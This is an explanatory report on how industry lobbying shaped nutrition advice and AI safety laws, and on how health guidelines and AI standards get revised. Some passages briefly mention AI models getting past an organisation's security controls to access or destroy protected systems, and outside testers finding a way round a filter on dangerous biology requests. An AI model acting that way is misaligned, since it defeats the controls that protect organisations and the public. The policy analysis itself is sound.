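|---|---|---|
| Funding the research | A company pays for studies or reviews that are likely to suit it | Funding statements, and whether the authors judged unwelcome studies more harshly |
| Setting the agenda | A group gets officials to discuss its preferred problem, often by writing the first proposal | Phrases and omissions that the final rule shares with the group's proposal |
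| Softening the wording | A ban becomes advice, or a limit becomes looser | Successive drafts, side by side |
| Moving the decision | The question passes to a body closer to the industry | Who asked for the move, and whether they asked before it happened |
| Delay | Opponents ask for more time or more study | Whether they said what evidence would satisfy them |
| Voluntary substitute | Companies make a promise in place of a law | Penalties, named auditors, and whether opponents of a bill cite the promise |

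For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry instead of the public. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, 13 mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics and nine mentioned information management. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. These counts reflect what experts notice, which may differ from what works. Agenda-setting is also the hardest route to trace, because if a topic never reaches the first draft, there is no earlier text to compare that draft with.

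### The advice on meat in 1977

The US Senate committee published its advice on meat twice in 1977. In February, its *Dietary Goals* told Americans to "decrease consumption of meat and increase consumption of poultry and fish". The December edition told them to "decrease consumption of animal fat" and to "choose meats, poultry, and fish which will reduce saturated fat intake". Someone following the new advice could eat as much beef as before, provided it was lean.

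The first edition of *Dietary Goals for the United States* (1977), by the Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs, advised Americans to eat less meat. Cattle producers protested at a hearing that March. Senator Robert Dole of Kansas, a big beef state, asked their representative whether he would prefer a line about eating more lean meat. "Decrease is a bad word, Senator," he answered, according to *The McGovern Report*, published by a site that promotes plant-based diets. The second edition, also from 1977, dropped the advice to eat less meat, and Dole welcomed the change in his foreword.

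In a memoir hosted by Food Politics, Mark Hegsted, who advised the committee, called this the only major change and said he still thought the original advice was correct. That was a slight overstatement of how little else changed, since the committee's staff also added a goal on obesity and raised the salt limit from 3 to 5 grams a day. Hegsted also recalled that the committee's chairman, George McGovern, asked roughly 50 experts for their opinions, 24 of whom the Livestock and Meat Board had recommended.

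The meat industry almost certainly caused the rewording, but a real scientific dispute made it easier. *McGovern's Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs* (Oppenheimer and Benrubi, 2014) argues that the industry won its changes partly because scientists disagreed about what counted as proof and the senators were not equipped to settle the matter, not only because the senators gave in to political pressure. In another foreword, three senators led by Charles Percy of Illinois quoted one professor who expected a change of diet to prevent thousands of early deaths a year, and another who called such advice "premature, hence unwise". Percy wanted a warning in bold print, on the same pages as the goals, that the value of changing one's diet remained controversial.

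Some of the objections were useful. Percy pointed out that the committee had estimated Americans' fat intake from food supplies, which include fat that people trim off or pour away. Dole noted that expert panels supported a range of 25 to 35 per cent of energy from fat, wider than the 27 to 33 per cent in the committee's preface. The official guidelines later adopted an even wider range.

The new wording on meat is also defensible, because the diet-heart hypothesis concerned saturated fat and lean meat contains fairly little of it. But people can see how much meat is on a plate, not how much saturated fat is in it, so the committee made its advice more precise and harder to follow.

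In February 1977 the Senate voted for a general reorganisation of its committees, and at the end of the year it folded the nutrition committee into its Agriculture Committee, which looks after food producers. *The McGovern Report* presents this as a victory for the meat industry and quotes a New York Times editorial that compared it to "sending the chickens off to live with the foxes". But the February vote came before the meat hearing, so the industry may have welcomed the move without causing it.

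### The sugar industry's review of 1967

Hegsted was also involved in the best-known case of paid nutrition research. In *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz used old letters to show that the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, had paid for a review by Hegsted and two Harvard colleagues, Robert McGandy and Fredrick Stare. The foundation paid about $50,000 in 2016 money, set the review's aim, supplied articles and received drafts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in 1967 without mentioning the foundation.

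The review dismissed most of the evidence against sugar and recommended changing only fat and cholesterol intake. *In defense of sugar* describes the reviewers as stressing the uncertainty of the evidence on sugar while overstating the certainty of the evidence on saturated fat. A careful reader in 1967 could have noticed those uneven standards but, without the letters, could not have known who was paying for the review.

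David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer replied in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018) that food companies routinely funded nutrition research at the time, that journals did not expect authors to disclose the funding, and that the Harvard group already blamed fat. Hegsted's career supports their argument. In 1965 he published his own experiments on how saturated fat raises cholesterol, and in 1977 he helped with *Dietary Goals*, which told Americans to cut refined and processed sugars by about 45 per cent, advice the sugar industry would not have wanted from him.

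*The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* reports that the industry had quietly funded both Stare and Ancel Keys, the leading proponent of the diet-heart hypothesis, since 1944. The industry's influence may have gone deeper than Kearns and colleagues first showed, or sugar money may have been too common to explain who believed what. To find out, a historian would have to compare funded researchers with similar ones who took no sugar money.

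The payment probably made the review more one-sided, but there is much less evidence that it changed national policy. *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk* acknowledges the historians' objection but still claims that the collaboration led directly to the spread of sugary low-fat foods. The Senate committee gave its advice ten years after the review, and there were many other influences in between.

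The effect of industry money in AI research is just as hard to measure. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding or awards from them. Because these ties are so common, readers can learn little about any one paper from its funding statement. They learn more by checking whether its authors held convenient and inconvenient evidence to the same standard.

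### AI laws before and after

AI safety legislation became milder in both California and New York. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
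|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Banned | Not banned |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of that cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

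SB 1047 covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, so its maximum penalty for a first violation started at about $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

SB 1047 offers the clearest link between a company's request and a change in a bill's text. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators asking them to drop a proposed state agency and to stop the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. In August the legislators removed the agency and sharply narrowed the power to sue. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Meta and Google still opposed it.

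The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is harder to attribute to lobbying. Companies lobbied for the veto, but Newsom also gave reasons for it, and the experts he then commissioned recommended disclosure and outside checks. Their report gives SB 53 a published justification, though Newsom chose them after rejecting the stricter bill. But the report doesn't explain why legislators removed independent audits from SB 53 in September. A mid-2025 draft had required the audits from 2030, and the experts had favoured outside verification.

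A year later OpenAI endorsed two California bills that would set up independent safety assessments and regulate AI auditors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, writes that OpenAI had not previously supported some of the bills it now endorses, and that it reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. That is a reasonable basis for changing position, but it also shows why legislators shouldn't treat a company's objection as permanent proof that a rule is unworkable.

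AI companies and investors lobbied New York Governor Hochul for months before she signed the RAISE Act. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, signed the same month as the act, gave her another reason to stay close to California's version, SB 53. But the amended law kept the 72-hour deadline and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, so it is stricter than SB 53 in those respects.

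The second draft of the EU's code of practice, from December 2024, included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third, from March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks for them to consider. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blame company influence for weakening the code, and point to the separate workshops that model developers had with the chairs. The drafters could also have made the change because other EU laws already prohibit discrimination.

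Companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final code, complaining that it went beyond the AI Act. Safety and security commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final version, but the drafters had merged many of them, so the number of commitments is a poor measure of how much a text has weakened.

### Money on both sides

OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 458 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million.

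Those sums are small compared with the money raised for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light national rules, raised about $125 million in 2025 from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC can spend without limit on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. One of the group's first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

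Donation figures are public but easy to overinterpret. CSPI's *Beef and other food business donations funding congressional meddling on nutrition* reports that 30 senators who signed a letter criticising the 2015 dietary report had received more than $1 million from the food industry in the previous two years, more than half of it from the red meat industry. But meat producers give to politicians who already agree with them, and a senator from a cattle state might have signed the letter without a donation.

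Safety groups lobby as well. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, which in California means it helped develop and promote the bill. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. After critics pointed out that the company might profit from the bill's audits, he said he would give up his stake. Donors worried about catastrophic AI risks have also paid for fellowships that place AI specialists in congressional offices.

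These groups usually have less money than the companies, and most of their staff would not profit from a strict law. The groups can still exaggerate a risk, or get officials to focus on one kind of harm and neglect others. An outsider should check their funding and compare their proposals with the final text, as they would for a company.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared standards

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which asks the United States to lead work on global technical standards. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* lists what these could cover: how to measure capabilities, how to track AI systems' role in building their successors, how people should oversee automated research, and how severe an incident must be before a company reports it. The standards would not automatically create requirements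 for licences, pre-release reviews or approval.

OpenAI's proposal was well timed to shape the agenda. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI incidents that weekend, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to address the UN Security Council two days later, and Trump was to meet President Xi that week. Curi (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* that industry recommendations would heavily inform the American approach to China. OpenAI wanted the world's AI institutes to work through the US Commerce Department's AI standards centre, then called CAISI, whose duties include resisting foreign rules that burden American companies.

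Much of the proposal is sensible, since common measurements and incident reports would help any committee with little evidence. But whoever writes the first definition strongly influences what gets counted. Lehane proposes that companies notify an organisation if their models get past its security controls without permission and "materially access, alter, or destroy" its protected systems or confidential information. That would cover a serious break-in but not a failed attempt, which could be just as informative about the model. If a later law uses the same words, outsiders will know to check whether they came from this proposal.

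OpenAI had also published a plan for federal legislation in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* finds that the plan specifies preemption, under which federal law would override state laws, far more fully than the test methods, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. If Congress enacted preemption first, states could lose their rules before a replacement existed. Lehane's September article is more reassuring. In it, he supports state laws until Congress acts and promises that industry standards will "complement—not replace" compulsory ones. The fairest test is whether OpenAI would oppose a federal bill that contained the preemption without the safeguards.

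### Self-regulation and the White House accord

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the head of Cohere, a smaller AI company, called the group a "cartel" and asked who would write the rules. The companies are modeling the body on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the companies first wanted federal oversight but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

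FINRA works partly because brokers who deal with the public must join it, and partly because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve its rules. An AI body without either requirement could still write good tests, but a developer that disliked the results could leave.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. As NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it, each company should adopt four measures:

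- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The accord has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

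The accord looks like a voluntary substitute for a law, though it isn't clear that every signatory wanted a substitute. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both called for government rules, which Trump had resisted. The text also states that it may "make sense to codify" the measures in law. The accord could supply evidence for a binding standard if the companies name their auditors and publish the auditors' findings, but the critics will have been right if the companies' lobbyists start citing it as a reason to reject such a standard.

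### What a changed draft can prove

Lobbyists often know things that officials don't. A model developer can point out that a test doesn't work on the newest systems, just as the senators pointed out that people don't eat all the fat they buy. Even self-interested research can be correct. *The Fifty Year Rehabilitation of the Egg* recounts how American egg producers set up a centre to fund research and respond to criticism of eggs after health bodies advised people to limit cholesterol. The producers had a point, since the US government eventually dropped its cholesterol limit.

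The defence is weaker when only one side can afford to supply information. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing research and drafting that the legislators lack the staff to do. This help can affect a law without changing anyone's mind, because the better-funded side gets more done.

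A draft may move towards a company's position for reasons other than lobbying. Suppose companies object to 20 provisions and the drafters soften 12 of them. If the drafters also soften 9 of the 30 provisions that nobody objected to, or 30 per cent, they would probably have softened about six of the 20 anyway. Lobbying might explain the other six, but the drafters might also have softened those because they were badly written, which could be why the companies objected to them.

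In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted. Businesses may have sent better evidence, though it is hard to believe that the other commenters so rarely had a good point.

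Influence is undue when drafters make a change because of who asked for it, or for a reason they would not defend in public. Comparing drafts can show which changes to examine, but determining whether the influence was undue requires knowing why the drafters made them.

### Protections

Publishing every comment, with the name and funding of whoever sent it, lets opponents correct mistakes before they reach the final text. A company could send trade secrets or details of an attack in confidence, with a public summary. But publication achieves little if nobody can read and understand all the comments. The Senate committee printed 869 pages of views on its dietary goals, and Percy worried that few people would have time to read them.

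Drafters should explain how they handled the comments they received. According to Astrup and colleagues, outside experts submitted reviews questioning the saturated fat limit in the 2020 US dietary guidelines, but the advisory committee discussed them briefly at one meeting and did not acknowledge the disagreement in its final report. An AI committee could publish a log with each draft that lists every important change, who asked for it, what evidence they gave and why the drafters agreed. The log should also include rejected requests so that readers can check whether the committee treated both sides alike. Keeping it would take staff time, but far less than reconstructing the reasons from letters decades later.

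Groups with little money need help to take part in setting standards, even when they are invited. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding that doesn't come from the industry. California's Public Utilities Commission can already order energy and telephone companies to pay the costs of consumer groups that make a "substantial contribution" to a decision, including the fees of lawyers and expert witnesses. AI developers could similarly pay into a fund, with someone other than the companies deciding who receives the money. Groups would be paid after doing the work, so the smallest would need part of the money in advance.

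## How late health guidelines were revised

Bad health advice can last for decades even when no industry has an obvious stake in it. From the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, many childcare books told parents to lay babies on their fronts to sleep. Researchers now know that front sleeping is a major cause of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), in which an apparently healthy baby dies and nobody can find out why. American advice on peanuts, issued in 2000, also turned out to be the opposite of what parents needed.

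### Infant sleep

*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 83 books and pamphlets on infant care and pooled 40 studies of sleeping position to find when the advice diverged from the evidence. Benjamin Spock's bestselling *Baby and Child Care* recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in its 1955 edition and on their fronts in its 1956 edition. Spock later justified the change by saying that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might flatten one side of its head. Other authors repeated his reasons, which nobody had tested.

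Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence for Spock's claim about vomit. He was right about heads, though a flattened head is far less serious than a death. *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland* reports that flattened heads became more common there as parents began putting babies to sleep on their backs.

An early warning came in 1944, when a New York pathologist named Abramson noted that two-thirds of the babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, at a time when most babies slept in other positions. This led to a short campaign against front sleeping. In 1945 a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen they breathed fell only when he used a rubber sheet. He rejected Abramson's explanation. His experiment was evidence against one way front sleeping might kill,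 but it couldn't show whether babies who slept on their fronts died more often.

To find out whether sleeping position affected the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), researchers had to compare babies who had died with similar babies who were alive. A London team published such a study in 1965, and a team in Northern Ireland published another in 1970. Pooling the two studies gives odds of SIDS 2.93 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47), but nobody pooled them at the time. The British government began its "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991, and the American Academy of Pediatrics changed its advice in 1992. British books did not consistently recommend back sleeping until 1995, and Finland did not formally revise its guideline until 2000.

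The evidence in 1970 was weaker than its statistical significance suggests. The London researchers recorded the position in which dead babies were found but the position in which living babies usually slept, so the two groups weren't directly comparable. The leader of the Northern Irish study doubted his result because it was significant for the babies' usual position but not for the position in which they were found. A careful committee might have hesitated to reverse its advice on this evidence, but it would have had no good reason to keep recommending that babies sleep on their fronts. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a review should at least have led researchers to publish more studies sooner.

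Nobody published a study of infants' sleeping position between 1970 and 1986, although several teams collected data then. The first overview of the research appeared in 1988. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a systematic review from 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

The researchers call their method crude. For England and Wales, they assumed that from 1974 the death rate could have been 0.6 per 1,000 births, as it was in the year after the campaign, and counted 11,000 deaths above that level by 1991. They attributed the whole improvement to sleeping position and assumed that parents in 1974 would have responded as fully as parents did in 1991. If better advice had achieved only half as much, it would still have saved 5,500 babies. The main conclusion is well supported, because SIDS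 fell by 50 to 70 per cent in many countries after they changed their advice. *The changing concept of sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) cautions that part of the later American decline may have come from recording deaths under other causes.

The advice also made its own harm harder to detect. Families who follow health advice already tend to have a lower risk of SIDS, which Gilbert and colleagues call the "healthy adopter" effect. Suppose that sleeping on the front triples every baby's risk, and that 1 in 1,000 babies from low-risk families and 2 in 1,000 from high-risk families would die sleeping on their backs. If experts recommend the front and only low-risk families comply, 3 in 1,000 front sleepers die and 2 in 1,000 back sleepers, so front sleeping appears to raise the risk by only 50%. If experts recommend the back and only low-risk families comply, 6 in 1,000 front sleepers die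 and 1 in 1,000 back sleepers, so front sleeping appears to raise the risk sixfold.

The real studies show a similar pattern, with a pooled odds ratio of 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones. In the same way, even a useless or slightly harmful AI standard could look effective if the most careful developers adopt it first, because they would probably have had fewer incidents anyway.

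### Peanuts

In August 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics published a policy statement about infant formula for babies with allergies. One sentence said "high-risk infants" should not eat peanuts, nuts or fish until age three. According to WBUR's *Lessons from America’s peanut allergy flip-flop* (2025), paediatricians, officials and frightened parents came to treat this as a rule for every baby. British guidelines had given similar advice for high-risk infants in 1998.

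The share of American children reported to have a peanut allergy then rose from 0.4 per cent in 1997 to 1.4 per cent in 2008, according to AAFP's *The Long Arc of Recommendations to Prevent Peanut and Egg Allergies*. Those figures don't show that the advice caused the rise, since news programmes were already reporting an increase in 1998 and worried parents may have reported more allergies.

Researchers found a better clue by comparing countries. Peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Israeli children of similar ancestry. British babies typically ate no peanut in their first year, while Israeli babies usually started at about seven months, often with a peanut snack called Bamba. Because the families might also have differed in other ways, the same team set up a randomised trial, Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP).

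For *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*, Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues (2015) enrolled 640 British infants aged four to eleven months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. They gave each infant a skin test for peanut and excluded those with a strong reaction. They then randomly assigned the infants either to avoid peanut or to eat at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week, over three or more meals, until they were five. At that age, nearly all the children ate peanut under supervision to show whether they were allergic.

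| First skin test | Allergic at five, avoided peanut | Allergic at five, ate peanut |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction (530 infants) | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Mild reaction (98 infants) | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| Both groups | 17.2% | 3.2% |

For every seven high-risk infants who ate peanut, about one avoided an allergy. This may understate the benefit, because the researchers counted children in their assigned group whether or not they kept to the diet. Seven infants assigned to eat peanut reacted to it in a test at the start, and the researchers told them to avoid it. Parents knew which group their child was in, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference in a supervised test. The two groups had similar rates of serious adverse events. A follow-up in 2024 found that eating peanut early cut allergy in adolescence by more than 70 per cent, according to PhillyVoice's *More babies may outgrow peanut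 allergy than previously thought, study finds* (2026).

The official advice changed in stages. In 2008, experts withdrew the recommendation to avoid peanuts, after studies had repeatedly failed to show that avoiding allergenic foods prevented allergies, but they had too little evidence to recommend introducing peanuts early. In 2016, Australia told parents to give all babies peanut and egg in their first year. In 2017, a US expert panel's *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* advised parents of babies with severe eczema or an egg allergy to introduce peanut at four to six months, after a skin or blood test.

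### Allergy rates since the reversal

*Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (2025) used American medical records to compare children under four before and after the guidelines changed. The share diagnosed with peanut allergy fell by 43 per cent, from 0.79 to 0.45 per cent. The researchers estimate that about 60,000 children have avoided a peanut allergy, according to Castanet's *Advice to feed babies peanuts early and often helped 60,000 kids avoid*.

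The 2017 peanut guidelines may not explain all of the fall in peanut allergy. Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025) reports that milk allergy also fell in the same study, from 0.38 to 0.21 per cent, a drop of 45 per cent. Something else, perhaps a change in how doctors diagnose allergies, may explain part of both declines. Diagnoses are also an imperfect measure of allergy. In an Australian study that PhillyVoice describes, about a third of the babies diagnosed with peanut allergy who then ate peanut under supervision had no reaction.

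In a commentary quoted by HCPLive (2025), outside experts warn that the practices in the American study may not represent the whole country, and ask for larger studies that use supervised food tests. Australian researchers have done some of this work. They first found that peanut allergy in infants had fallen only from 3.1 to 2.6 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance, as InSight+'s *Early peanut exposure embraced by Aussie parents* explains. In a newer comparison by the same institute of more than 7,200 children, food allergy fell by 31 per cent overall, mostly because fewer children were allergic to peanuts and cashews, according to Nautilus' *New Evidence Suggests Exposing Babies to Nuts Curbs Serious Food Allergies Later*.

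Another Australian study, from June 2026, found that egg allergy had fallen from 9.2 to 7.6 per cent among infants overall, and from 34.6 to 21.9 per cent among those with early eczema. The newer comparison found little change in egg allergy, possibly because most children outgrow it. LEAP leaves little doubt that eating peanut early protects high-risk babies, but researchers are still working out how much the new advice has reduced allergies across whole populations.

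### Why the two mistakes lasted

By 1970, anyone who found and combined two existing studies would have had evidence against putting babies to sleep on their fronts. The advice to keep peanuts from high-risk babies was harder to test, because if every family had followed it, nobody could have seen what happened to the babies who ate them. Researchers noticed the problem because Israeli parents were giving their babies peanuts.

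A committee needs a different protection against each mistake. Assigning someone to search regularly for studies and pool their results would have helped with infant sleep. For peanuts, a search might have led experts to withdraw the advice sooner, but they needed a trial before they could recommend early exposure. LEAP began enrolling infants in December 2006, while officials still advised their parents to avoid peanuts, so a recommendation needn't prevent research if it allows for exceptions. A committee that issues untested advice could support such a trial from the start.

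### How quickly guidelines go out of date

In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2001), Paul Shekelle and colleagues measured how long ordinary guidelines stay valid. They took 17 guidelines that a US health agency had published in the 1990s, asked experts what had changed and searched for new research. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers couldn't reach a conclusion about one. They estimated that a tenth of guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, and advised checking guidelines at least every three years.

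In *The validity of recommendations from clinical guidelines* (2014), Laura Martínez García and colleagues followed 113 individual recommendations from four Spanish guidelines.

| Years since the guideline's evidence search | Recommendations still valid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 78% |

Researchers concluded that waiting more than three years to review a guideline may be too long. Even if each recommendation is unlikely to go out of date, a guideline with many of them is likely to contain at least one that has. If each recommendation has an 81 per cent chance of remaining valid for three years, and they go out of date independently, the chance that all ten in a guideline are still valid is only 12 per cent. Most would still be sound, however, so rewriting the whole document would waste a lot of work.

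The methods used in both studies can detect an outdated recommendation only if someone has published new evidence. By that standard, the advice to lay babies on their fronts would have looked stable between 1970 and 1986. A committee should therefore check whether anyone is still testing a recommendation before taking a lack of new evidence as reassurance.

### Living guidelines

In a living guideline, the panel updates one recommendation at a time while the rest stay in force, instead of periodically rewriting the whole guideline. Elie Akl and colleagues described the method in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in 2017. Reviewers repeat the same literature search at short intervals, often monthly, and add any relevant study to the pooled results. The panel meets again only if the new results might change its advice.

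The panel needs a rule for when to reopen a recommendation. Without one, it will either respond to every study or argue each time about whether to respond. Kaveh Shojania and colleagues used one possible rule in *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007). They counted a review as out of date if new trials changed whether a main result was statistically significant or changed the size of the effect by at least half. They also counted other signals, such as news of a serious harm.

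Statistical significance alone is a poor trigger for revising a guideline, because every extra look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. If a treatment does nothing and reviewers test the accumulated results at the usual 5 per cent level after each of ten equal batches of data, they will find a "significant" effect at some point about 19 per cent of the time. A panel can reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence at each look, or by reopening a recommendation only when the new estimate would change what people should do.

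The World Health Organization used a living guideline for Covid-19 drugs. In November 2020 its panel conditionally recommended against the antiviral remdesivir for hospital patients, because trials had not shown that it saved lives. In a later trial, remdesivir reduced hospital admissions by 87 per cent among people who were at high risk but not yet in hospital. In April 2022, about four months after that trial appeared online, the panel conditionally recommended the drug for these patients.

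Updating guidelines this quickly takes a lot of work. Martínez García and colleagues screened 39,136 references to find 69 that affected a recommendation, or one in every 567. At 30 seconds each, screening them would take one person about 326 hours, not counting the time needed to read full studies or hold meetings. Panel members also have to stay available for years. Australia's Covid-19 taskforce, which at first updated its guideline every week, stopped in 2023 after its government funding ended. An abandoned living guideline can be worse than an ordinary one, because readers may assume someone is still checking it.

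For this reason, Akl and colleagues reserve the method for questions that matter to decisions, are likely to attract new studies, and have answers those studies could plausibly change. A panel can review its other recommendations every few years.

### Do reversals destroy trust?

Frequent updates to guidelines could make people stop listening to experts. Rebekah Nagler's *Adverse Outcomes Associated With Media Exposure to Contradictory Nutrition Messages* (2014) lends this concern some support. Americans who had seen more conflicting news about foods such as coffee, wine and fish were more confused about nutrition and more inclined to think that scientists keep changing their advice. People who held that view tended to have weaker intentions to exercise and to eat fruit and vegetables, which experts have recommended consistently. But this was a survey, so people who already distrusted nutrition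 advice may have noticed the contradictions more.

Many people do follow reversed advice. The share of Australian parents who said they had given their baby peanut in the first year rose from 28 per cent in 2007–2011 to 88 per cent in 2018–2019. The United States reversed its advice in much the same way, but with less success. Castanet reports that only about 29 per cent of paediatricians and 65 per cent of allergists surveyed said they followed the expanded 2017 guidance. *Decision Support Tools Strengthen Early Peanut Introduction Practices and Streamline Data Automation* attributes this to gaps in doctors' knowledge, inconsistent messages and parents' fears. The difference between the countries probably owes more to how each presented the change than to any fears left over from the old advice, since Australia had given parents similar warnings. The Australian advice was also simpler, with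 one instruction for all babies.

In a JAMA Pediatrics editorial, Aaron Carroll and Ron Keren argue that the allergy story shows that "the original error was avoidable," not merely that science corrects itself (quoted by Howard and Anos in *Childhood egg allergies fall as early introduction becomes more common*). They want guideline writers to grade their evidence, reassess it regularly and say openly when they don't have enough to support a recommendation.

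Experiments suggest that such openness slightly reduces trust at first. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more. An unsure panel should therefore state how uncertain it is, using numbers if it has them.

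Acknowledging uncertainty can help preserve trust if the advice later turns out to be wrong. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Eleonore Batteux and colleagues showed 328 British adults a Covid-19 vaccine announcement, worded with either certainty or uncertainty, and then gave them information that conflicted with it. The uncertain wording partly protected trust and willingness to be vaccinated. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found something similar in five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, published in 2020. Playing down the uncertainty of Covid-19 projections could raise support in the short term, but a later reversal weakened that gain and could even reduce trust in science. However, emphasising uncertainty also eroded trust in some contexts.

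These experiments recorded survey answers that people gave soon after reading a few paragraphs. A parent who avoided peanuts for three years on a doctor's advice, and whose child became allergic anyway, may feel much more strongly.

How much a panel should hedge depends on how likely it is to change its advice. Suppose that admitting uncertainty immediately lowers trust by 2 points, and that a later reversal lowers it by 12 points if the original advice sounded certain but only 4 if it didn't. Admitting uncertainty then preserves more trust on average whenever the chance of a reversal is above 25 per cent. With these invented numbers, a panel would keep more trust by hedging advice like the peanut recommendation of 2000, but not by hedging advice it is almost sure of, such as laying babies on their backs.

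## Deciding when to revise an AI safety standard

A panel that admits it might be wrong should also say, when it publishes its advice, what evidence would change its mind. Later, members have reputations to protect and companies have spent money on complying. If early advisers on infant sleep had said what evidence would overturn their advice, the two studies available by 1970 might have forced someone to reconsider it.

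A revision trigger is a finding, event or date, named in advance, that obliges the committee responsible for a standard to reopen it. It shouldn't oblige the committee to change anything, because a standard with many triggers will produce false alarms. If ten triggers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of going off wrongly in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 40 per cent. A false alarm that only reopens the standard takes up a committee meeting, whereas one that changed the rules automatically would make every developer change its practice needlessly.

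### What to write down at the start

A hypothetical standard might require developers to filter out requests for help with dangerous biology. The committee would list each assumption the requirement depends on, along with the finding that would overturn it.

| Assumption | Finding that would overturn it | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Models without the filter noticeably help novices | Trials rule out a rise of more than 50 per cent in novices' success | Loosen |
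| The filter stops most attackers | Outside testers find a general way round it in under 20 hours | Tighten |
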